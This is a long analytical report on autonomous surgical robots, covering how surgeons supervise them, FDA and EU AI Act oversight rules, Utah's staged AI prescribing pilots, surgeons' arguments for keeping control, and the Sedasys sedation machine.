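The more often a robot requests a surgeon's approval, the less useful each approval is. SRT-H's stage of the gallbladder operation has 17 tasks, so a surgeon who approved every task in 200 operations would give 3,400 approvals, nearly all of them obviously right. Requesting approval only before the two cuts, when an error would do lasting damage, would reduce the total to 400. Similarly, the kidney robot's makers had a person check the plan before each stage.

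Most people imagine a surgeon watching a single robot, and most patients probably want that. This arrangement gives her the best chance of understanding the operation when the robot makes a mistake, because she has seen everything that led up to it. It is also the most expensive arrangement and the one in which she is most likely to get bored. The hospital still pays for a surgeon's time, but doesn't get the full attention she would give if she were operating.

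A surgeon who watches several robots from another city can't follow any of them properly, so they have to alert her when they need help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) contrasts a robot that estimates its own uncertainty and asks for help with one that leaves the human to decide when to step in, which requires her to monitor the robot continuously and predict what it will do next. The developers tested the robot that asks for help on a research version of the da Vinci that was manipulating soft material, with real people ready to step in.

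A robot that asks for help may also keep its supervisor's trust at a sensible level. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) describes people who supervised an object-collecting robot while doing a separate target-tracking task. Their trust fell after the robot failed or they had to interrupt it, but it could rise when the robot asked for assistance. A surgeon would have good reason to trust such a robot if it asked whenever it should. But a robot that is confidently wrong doesn't ask, and a network that has never encountered a crossing artery may not detect anything unusual.

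Two robots can also need the surgeon at the same time. If she supervised six robots, each doing an hour-long operation, and one operation in ten needed her for ten minutes, about 8% of calls would come while she was busy with another patient. That might be tolerable if the call was only for a second opinion and could wait. If it was about a bleed, the hospital would need somebody else to answer, probably someone already in the building.

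A surgeon who reviews recordings afterwards can't prevent an injury during the operation, but she can't wrongly override the robot either, so in the model's terms she causes no harm during it. She also has time to think. If she watched the recording the same evening and saw a clip on the main bile duct, the hospital could bring the patient back before the injury caused serious illness. She might also notice that the robot had hesitated in the same way in eleven recent operations, which eleven surgeons watching one operation each couldn't know. For a robot with a very low error rate, careful review of every case could plausibly prevent more injuries than a bored surgeon in the room.

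### Trouble that is not the robot's mistake

The model includes only the robot's mistakes, but operations can also go wrong for other reasons. Khanna and colleagues point out that even routine operations produce unexpected events, and that a surgeon may find something that changes what the operation should be. For example, a surgeon removing a gallbladder may see what looks like cancer, or find that scars from earlier surgery have stuck the bowel to the liver. Khanna and colleagues doubt that software will soon match the practical knowledge surgeons use in such cases, much of which surgeons can't put into words. They also want hospitals to have a plan for converting to manual or open surgery whenever a robot fails.

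This is the best argument for keeping a surgeon after robots have become very reliable. A robot could do its job perfectly every time, and some patients would still need rescue. With the invented numbers above, a surgeon supervising a robot that erred in 0.1% of operations would injure about 25 more patients in every 10,000 than she saved from its mistakes. She would offset that harm if she also rescued one patient in 400 from other trouble, which seems plausible.

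The need for rescue should shrink as developers train robots to handle more of these events. Bleeding is an obvious target, and Wang and colleagues already describe a robot that would find the source through blood and smoke and seal it. Other events will be harder for robots to handle, such as a loss of power, which more training data can't fix. In the review of children's operations with a da Vinci, somebody accidentally disconnected the power cable on two occasions.

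But a surgeon can be available to rescue a patient without watching the whole operation. Midwives deliver most babies without an obstetrician in the room and call one if something goes wrong. A surgeon could be on call for several operating rooms in the same way, doing other work until a robot, a nurse or the anaesthetist needed her. She would seldom be in the room to override the robot wrongly, and she would not have to stay alert through hundreds of uneventful operations. How far away she could be would depend on the operation. During a gallbladder removal, she might be able to be a few minutes away if someone at the table could press on the bleeding until she arrived. For surgery near the aorta, she would have to be scrubbed and ready to step in.

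An on-call surgeon would be sent only the worst cases, without having seen how they began. She would need better manual skills than today's average surgeon but would get far less routine practice. A hospital that stopped having surgeons watch every operation, and called them only when the robot got into trouble, would therefore still have to give them operations to perform themselves, including some the robot could have done more safely.

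## What regulators require of the human in the operating room

No American or European law seems to explicitly prohibit a robot from operating unsupervised. But a hospital that let a robot remove gallbladders with only a surgeon on call would still run into legal trouble, because it has to satisfy both device regulators and licensing authorities. Device regulators decide which machines companies may sell and for what purpose, while licensing authorities decide which people may practise medicine. Both systems developed on the assumption that a licensed person would be using the machine, so neither has clear rules for a machine that works alone.

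### What the FDA authorises

In the United States, the FDA authorises each device for an *intended use*, which the maker proposes and the agency can narrow. The intended use can specify who operates the device. The da Vinci's clearance, for example, covers helping to control instruments accurately and lists trained physicians as the users. A company that advertised the same machine for surgery without a surgeon would be marketing it for a use the FDA had not authorised.

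Surgical robots are also prescription devices, a federal category for equipment that is safe only under the supervision of a practitioner licensed to direct its use. This is the closest federal law comes to requiring a supervisor, but the supervision can be very light. For example, people with sleep apnoea use prescription breathing machines at home without a doctor present.

The FDA does not object to autonomy as such. In 2018 it authorised Digital Diagnostics' retinal AI, which gives a result without an eye specialist. It has also approved implanted defibrillators for decades, and these detect a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock within seconds, without a doctor intervening. But a defibrillator can take only a few actions, and its makers had to go through the strict premarket approval process.

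Surgical robots have had an easier path to market. Of the 49 that Lee and colleagues identified, 44 took the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The other five took the De Novo route, for moderate-risk devices that have no such predecessor. Only 19 of the 49 came with data from clinical tests, although all three of the level 3 robots did.

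A robot that operated without a surgeon ought to fail the 510(k) test. The test requires a new device to have the same intended use as the old one, and its technology must not raise different questions of safety. One such question is how the robot would notice a torn vessel. It doesn't arise with a teleoperated machine, because the surgeon is looking. Lee and colleagues report speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 would need premarket approval. They warn that the expense could shut out smaller companies and leave specialties with few patients further behind.

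The surgeon's role could also shrink without any single application proposing to remove it. Lee and colleagues describe "predicate creep", in which each new device differs a little from the last and the differences add up. One robot might stitch along a line the surgeon has drawn, the next might draw the line and wait for approval, and a third might ask for approval only in uncertain cases. The De Novo route could speed this up, because a device authorized that way can serve as the comparison for later 510(k) applications. The AquaBeam, a water-jet robot for the prostate, took that route in 2017.

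*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), an article led by surgeons and engineers at King's College London, treats predicate creep as a loophole that endangers patients. It cites a study of recalled AI devices, which found that most were recent products with poor clinical validation and many had been cleared through the 510(k) route. These findings are a good reason to require clinical evidence for each increase in autonomy, however small.

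Software updates create a related problem, because the FDA authorises a particular version. According to *Evolving surgical teams*, most authorised AI software has locked weights (the numbers that training produces), and the maker needs a new review to change them. Since 2022, federal law has let the maker instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again.

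For a gallbladder robot, such a plan might let the maker retrain the network on crossing arteries, provided the new version reaches a minimum score on a fixed set of test cases. It almost certainly could not let the maker remove the surgeon, because the changes have to stay within the intended use. A maker that wanted to reduce the surgeon's role would have to ask for that openly, so these plans are a better safeguard than a long series of 510(k) applications.

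The FDA has much less power over hospitals than over device makers. Federal law prevents it from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on a patient for a purpose the agency has not authorised. *Evolving surgical teams* reports that the FDA issued cautions when hospitals began offering robotic mastectomies, which it had not authorised. If a surgeon started a robot that was meant to be supervised and then left the room, the FDA could warn other hospitals, but the state that licensed her would decide whether to discipline her.

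### Who may practise medicine

American states define the practice of medicine broadly enough to include diagnosing, prescribing and operating, and they license only people to practice it. A robot under a surgeon's direction fits this system because the law treats it as the surgeon's instrument, no matter how much of the cutting it does.

Lee and colleagues report a concern that robots at levels 4 and 5, which make the decisions, would count as practising medicine. They regard this as more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA. FDA approval lets a company sell a device but doesn't license anyone to treat patients, so it wouldn't resolve the concern. Since a state can't prosecute a robot, it would presumably pursue the hospital or the company for practising without a licence.

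The on-call surgeon is a harder case. She has examined the patient, recommended the operation and chosen the robot, so she could argue that she is practising medicine and the robot is only her tool. Physicians already delegate work to assistants they supervise, sometimes from another room. But states wrote their delegation rules for human assistants, who have training and often licences of their own. A licensing board could reasonably decide that a surgeon who wasn't watching had delegated her judgment to a machine that isn't allowed to exercise it.

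State law therefore probably does more than the FDA to keep a surgeon involved, but it doesn't specify how involved she has to be. It is also fairly easy to change, since a legislature can create an exception or let an agency grant one.

China has gone further than most countries in restricting medical AI, though not for surgery. Its 2022 rules for online medical care bar AI from replacing doctors and from generating prescriptions automatically. Britain, which is outside the EU's AI Act, is working with the FDA and Health Canada to align their rules for AI devices, according to *Evolving surgical teams*.

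### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has come closest to a general duty of human oversight, in Article 14 of its AI Act. The article applies to "high-risk" AI, which will almost always include the AI in surgical robots. According to MDCG (2025), guidance from the national experts who advise the European Commission on medical devices, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. Lölfing, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, gives AI that controls a surgical robot as an example of a safety component.

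In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that AI used only for convenience, automation or assistance to the user doesn't perform a safety function. A surgical robot wouldn't fall outside the definition just because its maker says it "assists" surgeons, since the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people's health.

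Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, and it lists what those people must be able to do.

| What the overseer must be able to do | With a gallbladder robot | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it misbehaves | Know that its training left out crossing arteries | The maker has to disclose the gap |
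| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Keep checking the anatomy for herself | Awareness doesn't remove the tendency |
| Interpret its output correctly | Read the next instruction before the robot moves | She may have only seconds |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Take over and operate by hand | Nobody can reverse a cut |
| Stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Press a button | A torn artery keeps bleeding |

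Another article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Because people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, a hospital that only reviewed recordings afterwards would probably break the rules. But Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to be a surgeon, to be in the room or to watch only one robot at a time. A trained nurse with a stop button, backed by a surgeon a few minutes away, might count as effective oversight of a gallbladder operation.

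In the EU, national law would probably decide whether a nurse could serve as the required human in the operating room. EU device rules let each country restrict the use of certain devices to certain health professionals. The EU therefore sets the conditions for selling a robot, while its member countries decide who may use it, a division much like that in the United States.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical devices. It was due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the July amendments moved the date to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains that the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready. Until Article 14 applies, a robot has to meet the EU's medical device rules, which require makers to reduce the risk of user error. Those rules contain nothing as specific as Article 14 about overriding or stopping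 an AI.

Some robots may not have to comply even after that date. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A maker could launch a robot in July 2028 and sell it for years without complying, but it would have to forgo major software improvements, which is a serious drawback for a machine that learns. AI intended for use by public authorities has to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and this might include robots sold to public hospitals.

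The Commission can also stop applying parts of the AI Act where the device rules already give equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit and for which products, and Article 14 is among the requirements it may consider. It would struggle to justify dropping the article entirely, because the European Union's amending regulation forbids reducing the overall level of protection and the device rules have no close equivalent. It could more plausibly accept makers' existing documents on user error as partial proof of good oversight.

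Device makers wanted much more than this. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes the Commission's December 2025 proposal to move medical devices out of most of the AI Act's direct requirements, as part of a wider revision of the device rules. The July amendments did this for industrial machinery but not for medical devices. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that machinery won its exemption after sustained pressure from Germany. It would prefer a single set of rules for devices, which isn't unreasonable when one robot has to satisfy two overlapping laws. But those rules would then need their own version of Article 14, or the duty to make oversight possible would disappear.

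### Generating, selecting, executing and monitoring

"Effective oversight" is vague until someone specifies which parts of the work the human must control. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 offers a way to do this by dividing autonomy into generating, selecting, executing and monitoring. According to Nagy and Haidegger, an international robotics standard had used the phrase "degree of autonomy" since 1994, but nobody defined it properly until this report came out in 2017.

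During a gallbladder operation, generating might mean identifying the options of clipping a tube, dissecting further, or opening the abdomen. Selecting means choosing to clip, executing means placing the clip, and monitoring means checking that the clip has closed and nothing is bleeding. A surgeon can keep some of these functions and give up others, as the table shows.

| Function | Bone-milling robot | Endoscopic "copilot" proposed by Wang and colleagues | Robot with no surgeon |
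|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Software drafts the plan, and the surgeon can change it | Robot | Robot |
| Select | Surgeon | Surgeon chooses the task, and the robot chooses small movements within approved limits | Robot |
| Execute | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Monitor | Surgeon | Robot and surgeon | Robot |

These functions would let a regulator write a clearer rule than "a human must oversee the robot". It could require that a surgeon select every action that cuts or closes a vessel, and that a person monitor the patient throughout. The technical report doesn't impose any such rule, because it is only guidance. The IEC's safety standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, does contain requirements, but *Evolving surgical teams* points out that current practice treats most soft-tissue robots as ordinary medical electrical equipment, on the grounds that they can't act autonomously.

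### Oversight of decisions made in seconds

With the copilot, even a clear division of functions leaves a gap, because the surgeon approves the limits in advance but the robot chooses each small movement within them. Wang and colleagues hope to get the robot's response time below one second.

A surgeon can't supervise those movements individually. In the driving studies described earlier, the fastest people took 1.9 seconds to resume control. In that time, the robot might have finished one movement and started another, so the surgeon's override would apply to whatever it did next and come too late to stop a cut she objected to.

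The maker of this robot could argue that it complied with Article 14, because the surgeon chose the task, approved the limits and had a stop button. A critic could argue that it did not, because she could not have prevented the movement that caused the harm. The article's wording supports both readings, because it requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the robot's autonomy and the setting, but doesn't specify how much time a person must have to react or how many mistakes they must be able to catch.

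Slowing the robot down would make oversight easier but could hurt the patient. If an artery tore, a robot that waited five seconds for approval would give the surgeon a real choice, but blood would cover the view in the meantime. It would be better to pause before a planned cut, when the patient can usually wait. A regulator could require the robot to display every planned, irreversible action a few seconds in advance, but allow it to respond at once to bleeding within limits the surgeon had already set. The surgeon would then control the robot in an emergency mainly by having set sensible limits beforehand.

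*Evolving surgical teams* proposes a slower process in which the AI offers several options for the next step, each with a probability of success and a confidence interval, and the surgeon selects one, modifies it if necessary and carries it out. This would suit a decision such as whether to convert to open surgery, but would be little use to a surgeon trying to control sudden bleeding. The same article cites evidence that people working with AI do worse, on average, than the better of the two would alone, particularly on decisions. Giving the surgeon the final choice may therefore clarify who is responsible without improving the choice.

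Handovers of control from robot to surgeon need their own rule. Nagy and Haidegger distinguish between handovers the surgeon initiates and those the robot initiates. When the surgeon takes control, the robot has to yield safely and without delay. When the robot initiates the handover, it must also detect the emergency early enough for her to help, and she may have lost track of the operation by then. Nagy and Haidegger found that researchers who automate surgical tasks rarely test either kind of handover, so a regulator that wanted to set a minimum warning time would have very little data to base it on.

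The simplest solution would be to test the surgeon and the robot together. Before approving a robot, a regulator could require the planted-error experiment described earlier and set standards for how many errors surgeons must catch in time and how often they may interrupt good work. The maker would then have to show that surgeons can supervise its robot effectively, rather than just supply them with a screen and a button. The Commission could recommend such a test in the guidelines it still has to issue on applying Article 14. Otherwise, each notified body will have to decide what counts as effective oversight, and they may well decide differently.

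### Utah's staged release

Utah has tried another approach, reducing human involvement in stages as a system builds a record. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions there for chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension. It can renew only medication that a licensed provider has already prescribed, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can prescribe by itself. After that, about 10% of its prescriptions get a random safety review.

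The pilot gets around the licensing problem through a regulatory mitigation agreement, in which the state temporarily relaxes particular rules for one company. Dinsmore says the main legal concern is that the system would be practising medicine by doing things that the law reserves for licensed professionals. In effect, the state promises not to enforce certain rules while it watches what happens, but it doesn't give the AI a licence.

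Another of Utah's renewal pilots, with the company Legion, sets explicit pass marks for the AI. A physician checks the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and agreement with the AI's decisions must exceed 98% (at most four disagreements). The next 1,000 requests are reviewed afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99% (at most nine disagreements). The company moves to monthly samples only after passing both stages, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The AI must also hand a patient over to a human clinician if it detects signs of suicidality or mania, or if the patient asks.

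In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, Hooper Lundy reports. The Utah Department of Commerce emphasised in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the AI must refer complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always request one. Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in staged pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

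That is a fair description of the last stage, and sampling can miss many errors. Suppose an update made an AI get 1% of its prescriptions wrong, and a physician checked a random 10% of all its prescriptions, roughly the share in the Doctronic pilot. Among 1,000 prescriptions, ten would be wrong, and the physician would have a 35% chance of seeing none of those ten. This may be acceptable for routine renewals, because a provider has already prescribed the drug once and the patient can call a doctor if something seems wrong.

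### What would carry over to surgery

Several features of the Utah pilots would work well for a surgical robot. A regulator could limit the robot to one operation and to patients whose scans showed ordinary anatomy, much as Doctronic's AI can renew only what a provider has already prescribed. It could set pass marks in advance, require monthly reports and guarantee that every patient could choose a human surgeon. It could also make its permission temporary, so that the maker had to justify each renewal.

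Those numbers would not work for surgery. A robot that injured the bile duct in 0.6% of patients, twice the illustrative rate for surgeons, would have a 22% chance of causing no such injury in its first 250 operations. An injury in the next 1,000 would be only weak evidence against the robot, because one exactly as safe as surgeons would have a 95% chance of causing at least one. Counting injuries would take thousands of operations to give a clear answer, so a surgical pilot would need to measure something that happens more often.

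Agreement with a surgeon is a good candidate. If the supervising surgeon marked her own choice of tube first, as suggested earlier to counter automation bias, the researchers could count how often the robot's choice matched hers. With two tubes per patient, 500 operations would give 1,000 comparisons. If there were no disagreements, the true disagreement rate would probably be below about 0.3%, assuming the comparisons were independent. This would test only the choice of tube, not how well the robot clips it. Surgeons can also be wrong, so someone would have to examine each disagreement before counting it against the robot.

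The second stage of the Legion pilot, in which physicians review decisions afterwards, is the hardest to transfer to surgery. A physician can cancel a prescription the next day, often before it has done any harm, but a surgeon who reviews a recording the next day can't undo a cut, though she may find a misplaced clip in time to help. Handing difficult cases to a human is also much easier with prescriptions, because the patient can wait for a doctor to call back. A patient on the operating table needs someone who can reach the room in time and finish the operation.

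A surgical version would therefore have to keep a human close by for longer and let the robot do the safest parts of the operation without approval first. In the first stage, a surgeon would approve each irreversible action beforehand. In the second, the robot could place clips by itself while she watched, but would still need her approval before cutting. She would move to on-call duty only in the third stage, and only for kinds of patient in which takeovers had become rare and had gone well. Reviewers could check every recording in all three stages, since a review, even at a surgeon's rates, costs far less than a repair operation.

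The regulator would also need a rule for returning a robot to an earlier stage. If an update made the robot disagree with surgeons more often, the maker would have to go back to the first stage, and hospitals would suddenly need surgeons to supervise operations that had been running without them. A hospital that had dismissed those surgeons could not comply, so the regulator would have to permit the last stage only if hospitals kept enough of them employed and in practice.

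## The profession's case for keeping control, and the charge of self-interest

A rule that made hospitals employ surgeons and keep them in practice would protect patients when a robot failed, and it would also protect surgeons' jobs. Surgeons understand better than most people what can go wrong in an operation, but they have a lot to lose if robots take over. In 2026 several surgeons argued publicly for keeping control, and some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

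### What surgeons have asked for

In April 2026 *JAMA Surgery* published a commentary arguing that surgeons must lead the governance of AI in the operating room. According to Singer's reply, it warned that engineers, hospital administrators and regulators would otherwise write the rules by default, leading to liability falling on the wrong people, uneven training standards, a loss of surgical skill and less professional autonomy. It also objected that neither the FDA nor the EU's AI Act properly defines human oversight for decisions that take seconds, which is a fair criticism of Article 14 of the Act. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) quotes a passage, apparently from the same commentary, noting that many surgical societies have no standing liaison with regulators while developers and administrators "maintain constant presence".

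Lenworth Jacobs, a trauma surgeon in Connecticut, makes a more personal case in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (2026). The article appeared in June in the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily the College's. He worries that surgery will become a transaction between strangers, and he wants standards like those that the College and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, created in the last century.

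Jacobs overstates how far surgical robots have advanced. He writes that they have removed gallbladders without human intervention and that robotic surgery has reached level 4. But the Johns Hopkins robot did only one stage of the operation, on organs from dead pigs, and the survey of the FDA's records found nothing at level 4. Hospitals will still need to answer his questions about who is responsible for an autonomous operation, but they have more time to do so than his article implies.

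*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, a paper by a team at King's College London, asks who is "ultimately in charge". It predicts that AI will almost certainly become better than surgeons at forecasting what will happen during an operation, but that surgeons will still make the decisions, for three reasons. If humans stay in the operating room, it will be unclear who is liable for an error. AI trained on past data will struggle with emergencies, unusual patients and operations that nobody has done before. And surgeons generally know the most about the case, so hospitals have organised authority around them.

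The second reason is the strongest, although better training data would gradually weaken it. The first is odd, because the confusion over liability comes from involving both a human and a machine, and a hospital could reduce it by removing either one. The third is partly circular, because it uses the existing hierarchy as a reason to keep that hierarchy. The King's team also expect AI to combine video, scans and the patient's vital signs during the operation, which could leave the surgeon with less information than the machine has.

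It is hard to tell how many surgeons share these views. Congdon quotes a surgeon in a focus group who said that responsibility ultimately "falls on the shoulders" of the surgeon, but a focus group can't show how common a view is. Surgeons aren't unanimous. Devgan expects a robot to operate better than almost all of his colleagues, and Singer, also a surgeon, rejects surgeon-led governance altogether. A useful survey would ask surgeons whether they would still insist on being in the room if a robot had half their injury rate, and whether they would want a surgeon there if the patient were a family member.

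### Deciding whether to operate

If an ulcer is causing the pain that brought the woman with gallstones to the clinic, removing her gallbladder won't help, even if the operation is flawless. Somebody has to take her history, examine her, order tests and sometimes advise her to leave the gallbladder alone. Jacobs describes this as a central part of surgeons' traditional work. It is a good argument for keeping a human in charge of these decisions, however well a robot could operate.

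It is a weaker argument for keeping the decision with surgeons alone. In cancer care, surgeons commonly share it with oncologists, radiologists and pathologists, partly because specialists tend to favour the treatments they provide. Surgeons paid per operation also have a financial reason to recommend surgery. Whether an operation is worth the risk also depends on who or what will perform it. A surgeon who knew her own injury rate but not the robot's might turn away a frail patient whom the robot could treat safely, or accept one whose anatomy it had never encountered. Surgeons would need detailed records of the robot's results to keep deciding who should have an operation.

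### Consent and trust

Jacobs argues that patients must understand what the operation is, who or what is performing it, what outcome to expect, what could go wrong and who is accountable. A surgeon is well placed to explain this. Ehsan Jazini, a spine surgeon in Virginia, told Congdon that he talks at length with patients before robotic surgery, shows them examples and leaves the final decision to them.

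Jacobs also describes having major surgery himself. He found it comforting to see his surgeon immediately before and after the operation and to get clear answers on the morning rounds, and he calls that reassurance irreplaceable. All of it came before or after the operation, so it is a reason to have a surgeon who advises the patient and answers for the result, but not a reason for that surgeon to perform the operation. Jacobs did choose his surgeon for having performed a great many of the same operations successfully, but a robot with a hundred thousand successful operations would also be a strong candidate by that standard.

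The relationship between surgeon and patient that Jacobs wants to protect also faces bigger threats than robots. By his account, electronic records, shift work and the number of different surgeons a patient now meets had already weakened it while humans did the operating. If robots took over routine operations, surgeons might have more time for patients, or hospitals might employ fewer surgeons.

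Money can compromise the person who obtains consent. Jacobs cites a 2026 study that found an association between industry payments to surgeons and greater use of surgical robots. The payments may not have caused the greater use, since companies may well pay surgeons who already like their machines. But the association complicates the charge that surgeons will resist robots to protect themselves. Today's robots need a surgeon at the controls, so a surgeon can profit from promoting them. The surgeon's interests would change if the maker offered a robot that didn't need a surgeon.

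### Inventing new operations

*Evolving surgical teams* credits surgeons with a long record of innovation, and its examples of advances that transformed surgery include anaesthesia, antiseptic surgery and the joining of blood vessels. Surgeons can't claim all of these, because a dentist, William Morton, gave the famous public demonstration of ether in 1846. But Joseph Lister, who introduced antiseptic surgery, and Alexis Carrel, who worked out how to stitch blood vessels together, were surgeons.

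A robot that learns by imitation needs somebody to have done the operation first. The two research assistants who taught SRT-H to clip and cut had no clinical role, so a non-surgeon can demonstrate a known technique, but surgeons had developed it. If people stopped operating by hand, they would find it harder to notice that a different approach might work, or to try it on the first patient. This is the only one of the profession's arguments that clearly supports surgeons *performing* operations.

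The need to invent new operations would keep only a few surgeons at work, however. Most surgeons never invent one, and those at a handful of research hospitals could do the inventing. Robots may also get better at it. The Hong Kong robot learned to control its instruments in a simulator, and a system that practises in simulation can try movements that no surgeon has made. A person would still decide that a patient might benefit from a radically new operation, and ask her to be the first to have it, for as long as she wanted to hear the case from a person.

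### Looking after complications

When an operation goes wrong, surgeons usually have to put it right. In 2026 a surgeon in London used telesurgery to remove the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away, and Jacobs asks who would have dealt with a serious complication. A team in Gibraltar would have had to do it, and an autonomous robot would also need a local team. This supports having a surgeon on call, as described earlier.

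Many complications appear days after the operation, and surgeons share the work of treating them with other specialists. If bile leaks after a gallbladder operation, a gastroenterologist can often treat the leak by placing a small tube in the bile duct through an endoscope, while a radiologist drains the fluid. The worst injuries still need a surgeon to repair them.

Surgeons also learn from aftercare how their operations turned out. Jacobs points out that a robot's software can track every movement and the length of the operation, but these records don't capture later complications or long-term results. A hospital that judged its robots on such records might reward speed. Surgeons who see patients again in the clinic are well placed to notice if a fast robot's patients keep returning with narrowed ducts. This gives surgeons a good claim to help decide how hospitals measure robots, whether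 or not they perform the operations themselves.

### Singer's charge and the surgeons' reply

Singer accepts much of the *JAMA Surgery* commentary's account of the problem but rejects its solution. The commentary warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Singer agrees that this happens, but argues that putting surgeons in charge would only replace one set of insiders with another. Surgeons could write standards that favour themselves, delay new methods and narrow patients' choices, while sincerely believing that they were protecting patients.

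Singer's main comparison is with nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe. Some American states let them practise only under an agreement with a physician. He argues that such laws have long limited competition, often with little evidence that patients do better. He also cites certificate-of-need laws, which require a hospital to show that an area needs a new facility before opening one. Legislators meant these laws to control costs, but Singer contends that established hospitals have used them to keep competitors out.

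The comparison is uncomfortable for surgeons because under both rules a physician would supervise someone or something that could do the work alone, and would collect part of the payment. But nurse practitioners have their own training and licences, and researchers can compare states that restrict them with states that don't. Nobody has a similar record for a robot that operates on soft tissue. Requiring a surgeon in the room is reasonable while the robot's injury rate is unknown, but it would start to look like protectionism if surgeons still demanded it after good trials had shown that their presence prevented no injuries.

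Patients have a direct interest in two of the four concerns raised in *JAMA Surgery*, consistent training and surgeons who can still operate. They have much less interest in surgeons' professional autonomy, and liability that falls on the wrong doctor mostly hurts the doctor. *Evolving surgical teams* also gives Singer some support. It favors having the surgeon choose among the AI's options, and counts it as an advantage that this restricts information to the core decision-makers. Yet it earlier warns that surgeons who see themselves as the only decision-maker can cause catastrophes by ignoring colleagues' concerns, and it expresses the hope that AI will help nurses and assistants speak up. The arrangement would make the chain of command clearer, but it would protect the surgeon's authority better than it protected the patient, because a nurse who can't see that the AI rated the surgeon's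 choice as dangerous will find it harder to object.

Surgeons can reply that if they don't write the rules, someone else will, and that makers and administrators have interests of their own. A maker would like regulators to judge its robot on smooth movements and completed tasks, because those are easy to count and its robot does well on them. An administrator might care most about how many patients are discharged each week. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), describes professional societies as "uniquely positioned" to keep the measures clinically meaningful. It suggests that they join FDA-recognised groups in which companies and public bodies set shared benchmarks. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, also from SAGES, adds that many hospitals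 lack both the money and the technical skill to oversee AI by themselves.

This reply is persuasive about measurement. The developers of the gallbladder, kidney and knee robots each chose a different measure of success, and surgeons could tell them which results matter to patients. Professional bodies have already started related work. *Governance Framework for Safe and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2026), published in the *Journal of the American College of Surgeons*, gives recommendations for AI that supports surgeons' decisions. The recommendations came from a formal consensus process, so they show what the participants agreed on, but a hospital would still have to find out whether following them made anyone safer.

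Singer's own proposal has a different weakness. He would rely on clear liability, honest disclosure and patients' choices, while specialty societies and private evaluators could advise but not veto. That works best once there is plenty of outcome data, and patients and evaluators would have little of it for a new robot. The evaluators might also depend on robot makers for their income, which would be another form of capture.

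Singer writes that "input is not the same as authority", and this distinction is a better response to both sides than his market is. Surgeons should have a large say in which outcomes to measure and which patients to test a robot on, but a much smaller say in whether a robot that does well on those measures still needs a surgeon, because their own livelihoods depend on that decision. Aviation, Jacobs's favourite model, works roughly this way, with pilots advising on safety standards and public authorities issuing them.

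### Sedasys, the automated sedation machine

Doctors and a machine maker have already had a dispute of this kind. Sedasys, a machine from the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon, gave the sedative propofol to healthy or mildly ill adults during colonoscopies and stomach examinations. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and its American label restricts it to people trained in general anaesthesia. Sedasys would have let a nurse give it, working with the doctor doing the examination.

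The team chose a dose rate, and the machine monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested alertness by using a sound or vibration to prompt the patient to squeeze a handset. If oxygen began to fall or breathing slowed, the machine paused the drug and resumed at a lower rate. If the problem became serious, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. In the terms used for surgical robots, this was supervised autonomy for one narrow task.

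The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted anesthesia machine. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, the society objected that the machine lacked safety data, was limited in how it measured oxygen and carbon dioxide, and could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness. An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions in May 2009, but the agency rejected the machine in 2010, and the society supported that decision.

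The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) shows that the objections were partly justified. In the main trial, colonoscopy patients on Sedasys had less oxygen deprivation and recovered faster than patients who received older sedatives in the usual way. But their sedation was also more often deeper than intended. And because the trial compared Sedasys with the older drugs, it couldn't show whether the machine was as safe as an anaesthesiologist giving propofol.

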